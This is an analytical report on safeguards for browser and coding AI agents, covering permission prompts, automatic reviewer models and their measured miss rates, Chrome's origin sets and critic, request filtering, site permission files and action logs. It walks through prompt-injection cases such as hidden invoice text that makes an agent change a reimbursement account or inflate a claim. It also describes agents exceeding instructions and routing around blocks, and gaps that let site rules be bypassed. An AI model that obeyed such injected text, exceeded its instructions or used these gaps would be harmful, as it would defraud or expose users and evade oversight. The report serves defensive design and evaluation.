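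Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic gives a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

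The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee with a payroll account open. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the alternative. Still, a 13.6% refusal rate would be reassuring only if real users behaved very differently from the testers, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

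People seem to pay more attention when approving a whole plan than when approving a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably rejected some of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as poor quality. Even so, the difference supports Claude in Chrome's practice of asking the user at the start to approve a plan that names the websites.

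Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who allowed every command beginning with "python", which amounts to allowing almost anything. In a browser, the equivalent is clicking "Always allow" on each site until the prompts stop.

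### Automatic review

Both vendors now offer to replace many of the prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits its access to files and the network, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature of the same name that lets a separate agent answer these requests in the user's place. The reviewer reads a condensed transcript of the conversation, including the results of the agent's earlier actions, and returns a decision with a reason. After a denial, the agent has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row end the turn.

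This greatly reduces interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, which left three for a person to decide.

Anthropic's version, auto mode in Claude Code, shows its reviewer less. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer toward a bad decision, and the content because it may contain a prompt injection. As a result, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent found an account number the user never mentioned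 in the invoice or made it up. A separate check scans incoming content for injected instructions and warns the agent about them.

Both companies have published the share of dangerous actions that their reviewers failed to stop:

| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
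| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. OpenAI's 0.7% covers three kinds of attack. The figure rises to 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues include deletions and data tampering, although they consider many of those misses not serious enough to block. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases, but all of them were real. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. That mistake could easily occur in a browser, where an instruction such as "Deal with these invoices" may or may not authorise the agent to submit the claims.

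False alarms are rare by comparison. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, and OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in internal use. The reviewers may do worse on unclear cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reported that, in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

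In one evaluation that used a browser, Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, including tasks in which the agents worked from screenshots. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the Claude models still resisted nearly all attacks, with an average of 0.09% succeeding. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer was 19.03%, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the results don't measure the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test.

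The two reviewers cover different parts of a browser task. OpenAI includes access to a new website among the requests that Auto-review handles, but Auto-review does not check actions that the agent's permissions already allow. OpenAI's page for administrators refers only to "eligible browser actions" and does not define them. Auto-review might check the agent's first visit to the supplier's portal but none of its later clicks there. Anthropic says that automatic approval in Claude in Chrome reviews every action, but it has not published error rates for that product.

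Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but few people seem to do that for long. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI lets administrators turn off automatic review for all browser use or for particular sites, so a company could keep it for the supplier's portal and require a person's approval for email.

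### What a site rule does not cover

A site rule controls whether the agent may use a site, but most business sites host both harmless and harmful actions. In the expense system, the agent can enter an invoice. If the employee's account permits it, the agent may also be able to approve a colleague's claim or change the bank account that receives reimbursements. All three may take place at the same origin, with no upload, download or special use of the debugger to set them apart. In that case, neither OpenAI's separate permissions nor Anthropic's lists would distinguish between them.

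Site rules also don't stop an agent from moving information between allowed sites. If a company allows both email and a supplier's portal, an agent misled by a hidden instruction could copy a confidential message into the portal's contact form without visiting a blocked address. An administrator can reduce this risk by allowing fewer sites, but the list must still include every site an employee's tasks require.

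OpenAI's own guides also suggest, though less directly than Digital Matters, that site rules don't apply when ChatGPT operates a browser through Computer Use. The site rules belong to Browser Use, which the page for administrators defines as work through the built-in browser or the Chrome extension. Computer Use has its own rules, which list applications instead of addresses. *Using your computer and browser* also directs users to separate controls for desktop applications and websites. According to the guide *Computer Use*, an agent that a user allows to operate a browser this way can interact with pages where the user is already signed in. OpenAI does not say in any of these guides that a site rule would stop it.

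If the purchasing employee approves Chrome as an application, the agent could switch to the payroll tab even though the company has blocked payroll for Browser Use. Auto-review would not review that approval, because requests to use an application still go to the user. The agent may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions, but it has to judge which actions those are. An employee who chooses "Always allow" for Chrome won't see the application request again.

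OpenAI has closed a similar loophole by preventing Computer Use from operating terminal applications or Codex itself, because automating them could bypass Codex's security policies. But Computer Use can operate browsers, and OpenAI suggests having the agent use a different browser so that the user can keep working in their usual one. If a company blocks only Chrome, the agent may therefore still be able to use Edge or Safari. It is safer to block all applications by default and allow only the non-browser applications the work requires, with separate rules for Mac and Windows.

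## Limits worked out for each task

Site rules stay the same from one task to the next, so the agent can usually reach more sites than a single task requires. The alternative is to work out from the user's request which sites or actions the task needs, and refuse everything else until the task ends. Google has built a version of this into auto browse, and university researchers have built a finer-grained one. In both, a model has to turn a request in ordinary language into permissions, and it may get some wrong.

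### Origin sets in Chrome

An origin set is the list of origins an agent may read from or act on during one task. Parker's December 2025 design gives each session two sets. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it can also click and type. Many pages contain frames, which display content from another site, such as an advert. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model.

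Adding a new origin takes three steps:

1. The planning model proposes to visit the origin. A prompt injection may have influenced the proposal.
2. A gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. Google keeps untrusted web content away from this function, so an attacker can't give it instructions through a page.
3. If the function approves, Chrome adds the origin to the list and opens the page.

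The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself.

Chrome also uses ordinary code to allow a web address written by the model only if the address is known and public. An address can carry data, so an agent could otherwise give away the employee's bank details just by opening an attacker's address with the details added to the end. The address of an individual invoice presumably isn't known and public, so the agent would have to reach the invoice by clicking links.

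For the invoice errand, the gating function should approve the supplier's portal and the expense system. If hidden text in an invoice sends the agent to payroll for the employee's bank details, the function should reject payroll as irrelevant. But the origin sets won't stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to replace the reimbursement account in the expense system with the attacker's, because they, like site rules, don't distinguish between forms on the same origin.

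The read-only list may also help less than it seems to. Data can pass from any origin the agent can read to any origin where it can write. Ideally the portal would be read-only, so that invoice details could move into the expense system but nothing could move back. But the agent probably has to click to download the invoices, and Parker's design allows clicks only on read-writable origins. Both sites would then be writable, and information could leak in either direction, as it can between two sites on an allowlist.

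### Which parts run today

Parker wrote that Chrome's first implementation was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable set. This version can limit where the agent clicks and types, but it has no separate list to keep unrelated frames from the model. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported that Google launched auto browse about seven weeks later, on 28 January 2026.

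At about that time, outside researchers used purpose-built test pages to compare seven browsers and extensions with AI agents, including Chrome (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins, including parts the user would have had to scroll to see. The researchers asked for summaries and answers about a page, which Gemini can also provide outside auto browse, so the test is only indirect evidence about the origin sets. Still, the result is what one would expect if Chrome had no read-only list.

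Frames matter because they give the model content from two sites at once. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe, a malicious advert inside a page contains instructions for the agent to include the rest of the page in its summary and type that summary into a form that submits automatically. The attack worked against ChatGPT Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since discontinued. They also found the conditions for the attack in Chrome, but they tried only simple injections there and none worked. Under Parker's full design, the model would not receive the advert's text if the gating function classified the advert as irrelevant.

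A file in Chromium's public code (Chromium, 2025) describes a set of origins that the agent may open without further confirmation. Google's servers can add origins to the set, and so can a confirmation by the model or the user. The user has to confirm sensitive sites separately, even if they are already in the set. The check on navigation covers the main page in a tab but not the frames inside it.

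The default settings are weaker than the design. In a June 2026 copy of the settings file from Chromium (2025), the general check on moves between origins is on, but the setting that requires confirmation of a new origin is off. According to comments in a companion file from Chromium (2025), this confirmation would normally come from a server, and Chrome can also run the check in a trial mode that records the server's answer without acting on it. With these defaults, Chrome would still check a list of blocked sites and ask about sensitive ones, but it apparently wouldn't stop the agent just because a site was new to the task.

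Users may not get these defaults, because Google can change such settings remotely. Google may also reject irrelevant origins on its servers, where outsiders can't inspect the code. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), the newest official description, says that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to the task, but it doesn't mention a read-only set. Administrators therefore shouldn't assume that auto browse ignores unrelated frames.

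Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google also hasn't explained how the gating function judges relevance, and that nobody outside the company knows how well it withstands malicious input. Keeping page text away from the function helps, but an attacker still has some influence through the planner's proposals. For example, an invoice might falsely state that the supplier has moved its billing to a new site with a plausible name. A function that receives only the task and the proposed address could reasonably approve the new site.

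### A checker that does not read the page

Chrome's other main safeguard is a second Gemini model, called the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each action the planning model chooses serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which must choose another. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. Google reasons that a prompt injection can't manipulate a model that never reads it. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, but points out that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject the action.

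How well this works depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify. If it included the site and the name of the form field, the critic could probably catch the attempt to replace the reimbursement account, because the user asked for three claims and said nothing about bank details. The critic could then stop some of the harm that the origin sets let through.

The critic would have much more trouble catching a false amount. Suppose hidden text in a £1,480 invoice makes the agent enter £4,180. The user asked the agent to type an amount into an expense claim, and the critic isn't shown the invoice. The click on "Submit" would look the same whether or not the form was accurate. Anthropic's reviewer for coding agents has a similar limitation.

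Google could give the critic more of the page, but an attacker may be able to write any of the extra text, even a button's label. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but neither Google article gives an error rate, so it is hard to say how much protection the critic adds.

In addition to the critic, Chrome has a classifier that scans each page for prompt injections while the agent works. The agent is also supposed to pause for the user before purchases, payments and messages. The classifier does read the page, so it might catch the hidden text in the invoice, but Parker concedes that it can't flag everything.

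### Filtering requests instead of clicks

In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) present ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that checks the requests a browser sends to a website. It checks requests instead of clicks because a click at a given point on the screen might open an email or delete one, depending on what the page shows there. Blocking the agent's commands doesn't work well either. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

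A request is easier to interpret because it has an address and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. The agent normally has to send a particular request to change anything on the website's server, whatever route it takes through the pages.

Meng and colleagues use GitLab, a service where programmers store and review code, as an example. GitLab users can add an SSH key, a credential that lets a computer connect to their account without a password. An attacker who tricked an agent into adding the attacker's key could keep reading and changing the victim's code long after the task ended. A user adds a key by pasting some text and clicking a button, which makes the browser send a POST request to the path /-/user_settings/ssh_keys.

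If a user asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, which is a report of a bug or other problem, ceLLMate works as follows:

1. GitLab's developers have already published an agent sitemap, a file that matches requests to named actions. One entry identifies the POST request above as adding an SSH key.
2. The developers, or another trusted party, have also written policies that allow, deny or set conditions on those actions. One policy might allow reading issues and another might allow writing them.
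3. A language model reads the user's task and names the websites it requires. For each site, it then chooses the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish.
4. The user sees the chosen policies in a dialog and can change them before agreeing.
5. The extension intercepts every request in the agent's session and looks it up. Commenting on the issue is allowed. Adding an SSH key isn't, so the extension blocks the request.

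The model in step 3 receives only the task and the policy descriptions, and it finishes before the agent opens a page, so a prompt injection on GitLab comes too late to affect the permissions. ceLLMate's model makes its decisions once and ordinary code applies them, whereas Chrome's critic has to judge every action during the task.

Policies can also include conditions. For a task with a budget of $50 on Amazon, the model fills in 50 as the maximum, and the extension compares it with the total before allowing the order. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the checkout page and store it. An agent could still exceed the budget by placing two orders of $49, so Meng and colleagues added an optional counter that limits how often an action can happen. An agent could also order before the page had updated the total, so they slowed down rapid changes.

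### How accurate the policies are

To test step 3, Meng and colleagues assembled 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. They rewrote tasks from an existing collection, WebBench, to include realistic details such as a price limit. Two researchers independently marked the policies each task required and resolved their disagreements. A model got credit only if it chose exactly the right set of policies. For the scores in the last column, it also had to fill in every value correctly, such as a maximum price.

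| Model | Shopping (149 tasks) | Travel (36) | Code hosting (24) | Shopping tasks with values to fill in (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

In a separate test of about 750 tasks, the models named the right websites at least 93% of the time. GPT-5.1 was weakest on tasks involving one site, at 93.1%. If its errors in the two tests were independent, it would get both the site and the policies right for about 90% of single-site shopping tasks. All three models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

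The mistakes have different consequences. When the task was to create and rename a board on the shopping site Shein, one model allowed only the creation, so the agent would have got stuck halfway, which is annoying but safe. Another model chose more policies than it needed for creating a GitHub repository, which gives an attacker more to exploit. In a third case, the user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist at the retailer John Lewis, and the model allowed the agent to put it in the shopping cart instead.

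The user can correct such mistakes in the dialog. The dialog is as prone to approval fatigue as any other prompt, but it appears only once per task.

These results also come from tasks that the researchers rewrote for clarity. Real requests are often vaguer. If a user asks for a coffee maker without naming a shop, ceLLMate grants no access. "Deal with these invoices" would presumably get no access either, so the employee would have to name the portal and the expense system.

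### Twelve attacks on GitLab

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the extension blocks attacks. They used WASP, a set of prompt-injection tests for browser agents, but found its attacks too weak to be informative. Without ceLLMate, fewer than 17% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models, so a defence could look effective simply because most attacks failed anyway.

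They therefore assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent. For each of WASP's 12 attack goals on GitLab, they wrote a script that carried out the harmful steps directly. The goals included deleting a project, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker's SSH key. The user's task was to either comment on an issue or upvote it. The model chose the right policies for both tasks, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks.

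This is good evidence that the filter works when the policy is right and the attack needs a forbidden request, but weak evidence about other attacks. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's attacks on Reddit, where the agent's task already involves posting comments and most of the harm comes from what the comments say. They also didn't measure how often an agent can still finish ordinary tasks under these policies.

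ceLLMate slows browsing only slightly. A test of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with 100 entries in the site map (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model, so a user would hardly notice the delay. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

### The expense system behind a filter

Suppose the company has written a site map for its expense system, and the employee has asked for three invoices. A policy for this task might look like this:

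| Request | Named action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GET /claims/new | Open a blank claim | Allow |
| POST /claims | Submit a claim | Allow, at most three times |
| POST /claims/*/approve | Approve a claim | Block |
| POST /settings/bank-account | Change the reimbursement account | Block |

The filter stops the attack that the origin sets let through. Hidden text in an invoice might cause the agent to open the settings page and type in the attacker's account number, but the extension would block the request to save it. The extension would also block a fourth claim.

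The £4,180 claim would get through because the agent is allowed to submit claims and the user never named an amount for the extension to check. A condition could cap each claim at, say, £2,000, but that would block a genuine invoice for more and still let through a false claim for less. ceLLMate doesn't track whether the figure came from the invoice's total or from an attacker's hidden instruction, and Meng and colleagues leave that problem to other defences.

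Browser engineers and web developers discussed this kind of harm in November 2025 at a meeting of W3C, the web's main standards body. The minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), record one participant asking what would stop a shop from steering an agent to a slightly overpriced product. A spending limit wouldn't help if the price stayed below it. The participant also argued that people fall for different sales tricks, but many customers may use the same agent, so one trick could work on all of them.

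Another participant replied that a shop selling an overpriced sweater is less frightening than a shop, or a stranger's comment on its site, getting access to the user's email. On this view, software should first fix an "outer envelope" of sites the agent can act on for each request, and other defences can deal with the risks that remain inside it. That seems the right order for the purchasing department, because a leak of payroll records can't be undone, while an inflated claim costs a limited amount and the company's normal expense checks may catch it. But a company that processes thousands of invoices could lose a lot of money even if the agent never leaves its permitted sites.

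The filter also has practical requirements that the invoice errand might not meet. It applies to the agent's whole browser session, so an employee who kept working in that session would presumably face the agent's limits too. For ceLLMate, Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't use developer tools or read local files, and that no other extension is interfering with requests. Claude in Chrome controls pages through the debugger permission, which gives it some of the powers they rule out, so an attacker who took over such an extension might be able to get around the filter. Meng and colleagues suggest that administrators could enforce these assumptions with Chrome's policies, or that the browser itself could do the filtering, which would be more secure but would require a modified browser or the vendor's help.

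Some websites also exchange data through WebSockets, connections that stay open for live updates. The messages often use a site's own format, and ceLLMate doesn't filter them.

### Writing the site maps

Someone has to write a site map for each website where the filter will be used. Meng and colleagues expect the website's developers to do it, because they know what each request does and want to protect their customers. They compare the effort to documenting an API, the interface a site offers to other programs. Employers or independent volunteers could also write the maps, much as volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use.

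Their experience with GitLab was fairly encouraging. They wrote entries for 51 functions by hand, using the GitLab code that connects addresses to functions. But GitLab's code is public. A company that is an important enough customer could probably get a map from the maker of its expense system. A small supplier with an old invoicing portal has much less reason to write one, and the purchasing department can't see the portal's code.

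Maps also go out of date. A developer who adds a function or changes an address has to update the map, and a redesign can break the entries that read a figure from the page. Meng and colleagues suggest attaching permanent labels to important figures so that these entries survive it. If a map is wrong or incomplete, they say, protection falls back to what it would be without ceLLMate. A new way to change the reimbursement account could therefore go unprotected until somebody noticed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner make the same criticism more generally, saying that ceLLMate depends on correct policies and puts a burden on web developers.

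Origin sets need no site maps, which is a large advantage. Chrome can apply them to any website, including the old portal, because every page already has an origin.

### When the task changes

The user and the model can't always tell at the start what a task will need. Suppose the supplier's portal asks for a code it has just emailed to the employee. ceLLMate would block the agent from opening email, because the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. The employee would have to update the policy or fetch the code themselves.

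This inflexibility protects the user, because if a page could expand the agent's permissions by requesting something, an attacker's page could too. Chrome's design is more flexible, since the planning model can propose opening email partway through the task and the gating function can approve it. But the function has to decide whether email is relevant to a request that mentions only invoices, without seeing the page that asked for the code. If it approves, an attacker could get the agent into email by hiding a similar request for a code in an invoice.

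Follow-up messages are a harder problem. After the third invoice, the employee might write, "Now check whether we paid last month's." ceLLMate handles only tasks given in a single message. Meng and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. In those conversations, the system would have to decide which permissions to add and which to remove. One participant in the W3C discussion proposed that the user confirm access at the start of each task or part of a task, with the agent signed out of everything else. That would give a clear rule for follow-ups, but many follow-ups would bring back the approval fatigue that a single confirmation avoids.

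### Rules that a website publishes

Website operators have their own preferences about what agents should do on their sites, regardless of the user's task. An operator might allow agents to check prices but not to message other customers. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators state these preferences in a file called agent-permissions.json, which an agent reads before it uses the site.

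The file can contain two kinds of instruction. Resource rules state whether an agent may read, click or submit a particular part of a page, such as a button. They can also set conditions, such as letting an agent click "Post" at most ten times an hour or requiring it to ask a person before following a link. Action guidelines, which the operator writes in ordinary language, cover behaviour that doesn't correspond to one button. One example requires agents to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create. The file can also direct agents to an API, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

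Marro and colleagues modelled the file on robots.txt, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages not to visit. Like robots.txt, it includes no means of enforcement. They give three reasons for leaving this out: many small sites couldn't afford to run the necessary systems, a standard that covers only permissions is easier to keep stable, and methods of enforcement will change faster than the rules.

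An agent that ignores the file can therefore do whatever the site technically allows. The operator can still try to detect and block it, and has a clearer basis for doing so because the operator can check whether the agent broke a published rule. Marro and colleagues hope that agents will comply to avoid being blocked. The main search engines follow robots.txt, but programs that collect as much data as possible often don't.

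The supplier in the invoice example might allow agents to download invoices but require a person's confirmation before they change an order. If the agent's maker has built in the rule, ordinary code can enforce it. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that checks each click against the file before the click reaches the page. The guidelines in ordinary language, by contrast, work only if the model follows them.

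A dishonest site could also use the file to attack agents by putting a prompt injection in its guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise treating them with the same suspicion as any other web text. Even an honest operator writes the rules for its own benefit. A participant in the W3C discussion worried that a shop could mark its real price as unsafe for agents and offer them a higher one. An agent should therefore let a website's rules restrict its actions, but never expand what the user has allowed.

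Enforcement is hardest for host extensions, whose requests look like the customer's own. The supplier could count clicks and notice an agent that ignored an hourly limit, but it could not tell whether a person had confirmed a change to an order.

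## What action logs record and what they miss

Suppose the expense system accepts the £4,180 claim for a £1,480 invoice, and the finance team notices the error a month later. The agent may have misread the invoice or followed instructions hidden in it, or the employee may have typed the figure. To find out, the company needs an action log, a time-ordered record of what the agent did. The log lists actions such as page visits, form entries, uploads and approvals, and several parties each hold part of it.

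### Where the records are

| Record | What it captures | Who can read it | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work log | The agent's steps, in its own words | The user | What is the agent doing now? |
| Browser history | Pages opened, with agent visits marked in Chrome | The user | Which pages did the agent open? |
| Vendor's saved session | Prompts, page text, screenshots, the model's actions | The vendor; the user sees the conversation | What did the model receive, and how did it respond? |
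| Compliance export | Part of the saved session | The employer's administrators | What did the employee ask for, and what did the agent try to do? |
| Monitoring extension | Mostly conversations on AI chat sites | The employer and the monitoring vendor | Which AI tools do employees use, and for what? |
| Network log | Sites contacted, with times | The employer | Did this computer contact the expense system? |
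| Website's own log | Requests received and changes to the account | The website operator | What actually changed? |

According to Berschadski, Chrome's auto browse writes its work log in the browser tab, and Chrome's history tags background pages that the agent opened. A month later, those tags could help show that the agent had been in the expense system, if nobody had cleared the history. They wouldn't show who entered £4,180, because the history lists pages, not the text typed into them.

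The network log gives even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude in Chrome connects to the company's usual chat servers, a "bridge" server that Claude Desktop also uses, and telemetry services, which collect data about how the software runs. If an administrator sees these connections at the same time as traffic to the expense system, Claude may have filled in the claim, or the employee may have done it by hand while chatting with Claude in another tab.

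Monitoring extensions can fail to record the errand at all. Oso's extension captures prompts, answers and tool calls (the model's requests to use a tool) on ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Gemini. On six other services, including Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, it records only that someone used the tool. Its dashboard lists the AI app, the users, their devices and the date of last use. Oso does not list agents' side panels or ordinary business sites among the places it monitors, so its extension would probably not record the expense claim.

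The expense system's own log is the best evidence of the outcome. It should contain the amount, the account that submitted the claim and any later edits. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a security vendor's guide, similarly treats the connected service's log as authoritative for Anthropic's agent for Slack. However, the expense log can't show where the agent got the amount.

### What Anthropic exports from Claude in Chrome

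On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, administrators can export transcripts of Claude in Chrome sessions through the Compliance API, which lets a company's software fetch records from Anthropic. Anthropic's guide *Retrieve session transcripts* lists Claude in Chrome among the products it covers. A transcript contains the employee's prompts, Claude's replies, its tool calls and the text of the results. The guide gives no example from Chrome, but Claude clicks and types by calling tools, so the transcript should include each click it requested.

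Anthropic assembles the transcript on its servers from the requests that reach the model, and warns that the transcript does not show what happened on the employee's device. It may therefore include a click that Claude requested but the browser never completed. If the employee took over and changed the amount by hand, the change would appear only if Claude later read the page.

The transcript also replaces each image and PDF with a placeholder. This is a serious gap for the disputed claim, because invoices are often PDFs and Claude often works from screenshots. The company might find the tool call that typed "4180" but not the document that prompted it. If Claude received the invoice as text, the hidden instruction could be in the transcript word for word. By default, the API cuts off each piece of text in a tool result after 10,000 bytes, so an administrator investigating a long document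 should request the maximum of about one megabyte.

Anthropic may hold evidence that isn't in the transcript. Its automated safety checks on browser actions can receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check.

Administrators may also have to look in more than one place. Anthropic labels sessions from the extension's built-in chat "claude_in_chrome". Employees can also start browser tasks from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and those sessions presumably appear under Cowork's label. If a company has switched the extension's side panel to cloud sessions, it is less clear where those sessions are recorded. Anthropic keeps separate records for cloud sessions, but its description of them mentions only Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone and sessions started in Slack, not the side panel. The company could run a short test task and check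 where the transcript appears.

The Compliance API also has an Activity Feed, which lists events. A sample entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives the time, the event "claude_chat_created", and the user's email address, IP address and browser. This entry would show that the employee started a chat, but not whether an agent filed a claim.

Anthropic's audit log, which account owners download as a spreadsheet, contains even less. It covers a limited period and includes no chat content. It also has no separate entry for some settings changes. For example, only the Compliance API separately records when an administrator allows employees to import cookies into Claude's built-in browser.

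Transcripts of agent sessions became available only recently. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* described adding them for those two products as closing a gap. Harmonic Security, which had to reverse its earlier advice, dates the general release for Cowork to 26 August 2026. Anthropic captures sessions from the extension only after a company has enabled the Compliance API, and only while employees are signed in with their Enterprise accounts. A company that enables it after finding the £4,180 claim cannot get the transcript of that session. In organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the export leaves out Claude in Chrome.

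### OpenAI's records and the gap in Atlas

OpenAI's record of Chrome activity is limited to what enters the model's context, but that may be enough to explain the disputed claim. If the model read the invoice and typed the amount, the record should contain the page text or screenshot and the tool call. This limit is also better for privacy, because the employee's own browsing in other tabs would stay out of the record unless the agent read it.

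It is less clear how much of this an employer can export. In a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), OpenAI introduced a Compliance Logs Platform that delivers records within minutes as log files, each covering a set period. OpenAI says that nobody can change the files afterwards. The launch added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and use of Codex, the agent behind the Chrome extension. But a usage log might record only that an employee ran Codex. The announcement doesn't specify whether the files include each click in Chrome, so a company that needs this detail should ask for a sample.

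Atlas, the browser OpenAI closed in August 2026, shows that a vendor's business product may have no compliance records. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, Atlas sent nothing to OpenAI's compliance system and didn't connect to companies' tools for security monitoring or legal searches. OpenAI also warned that its usual rules for keeping and deleting business data might not cover agent activity, and it advised companies that needed any of these protections not to use Atlas. An administrator who assumed that ChatGPT's compliance records covered Atlas would have found no Atlas records there to search after an incident.

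Google's approach, as Berschadski describes it, focuses on the person using the browser, who can see the work log and the tagged history. He also describes data-loss rules that can block an agent from transferring confidential information, but he doesn't describe a way for administrators to export the work log. A record in the employee's tab is unlikely to help with a claim that is a month old.

### One invoice upload as a log entry

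The table below shows an invented log entry for the agent attaching one of the invoices to a claim. The last column shows what remains if the company keeps only the page address and click position.

| Field | Full entry | Address and click only |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:17 | 10:42:17 |
| Actor | Browser agent, for employee 2281 | |
| Task | Enter three supplier invoices as expense claims | |
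| Origin | https://expenses.example.com | https://expenses.example.com/claims/new |
| Action | Upload a file | Click |
| Target | Receipt field of the third claim; invoice-0417.pdf, with a fingerprint of the file | 612 pixels across, 448 down |
| Rule applied | Finance policy: allow uploads to the expense system | |
| Approval | Employee approved the site for this turn at 10:39:02 | |
| Result | System attached the file to draft claim C-20931 | |

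The short version could describe an upload, a deleted draft or a submitted claim. A button's position depends on window size and page layout, so an investigator would have to recreate the page as it looked that morning, which might be impossible after a redesign. If the log omits the actor, nobody can tell whether the agent or the employee clicked. Without a record of the rule and the approval, the company can't tell whether the agent exceeded its permissions or the permissions were too broad.

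The file's fingerprint is a short code computed from its contents, so the code changes if anyone alters the file. If the supplier's portal now offers a clean copy of the invoice, the company could compare fingerprints and see that it is not the file the agent uploaded. The company could then check the copy attached to the claim for hidden text.

This entry still wouldn't explain the £4,180. The log would also need an entry for when the agent typed the amount, including the value and the field. Recording typed values makes a log much more useful to an investigator, but it also reveals much more about the employee.

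No single party can easily fill in every field. The agent's software has the task, the action, the rule and the approval, but it can get the result only from what the page displays afterwards. The expense system has the result but not the task. Combining their records requires a shared reference, such as the claim number. Matching by time is less reliable because Anthropic gives all the transcript messages from one model call the same timestamp. The site rule and the user's approval would also have to come from another source, because Anthropic's transcript format has no field for them.

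### Telling a person from an agent

The website's log records results well but doesn't reliably show who produced them. A host extension's requests look like the employee's own, so the expense system's log will list the employee as the submitter even if the agent clicked "Submit". This could be unfair to an employee accused of inflating a claim.

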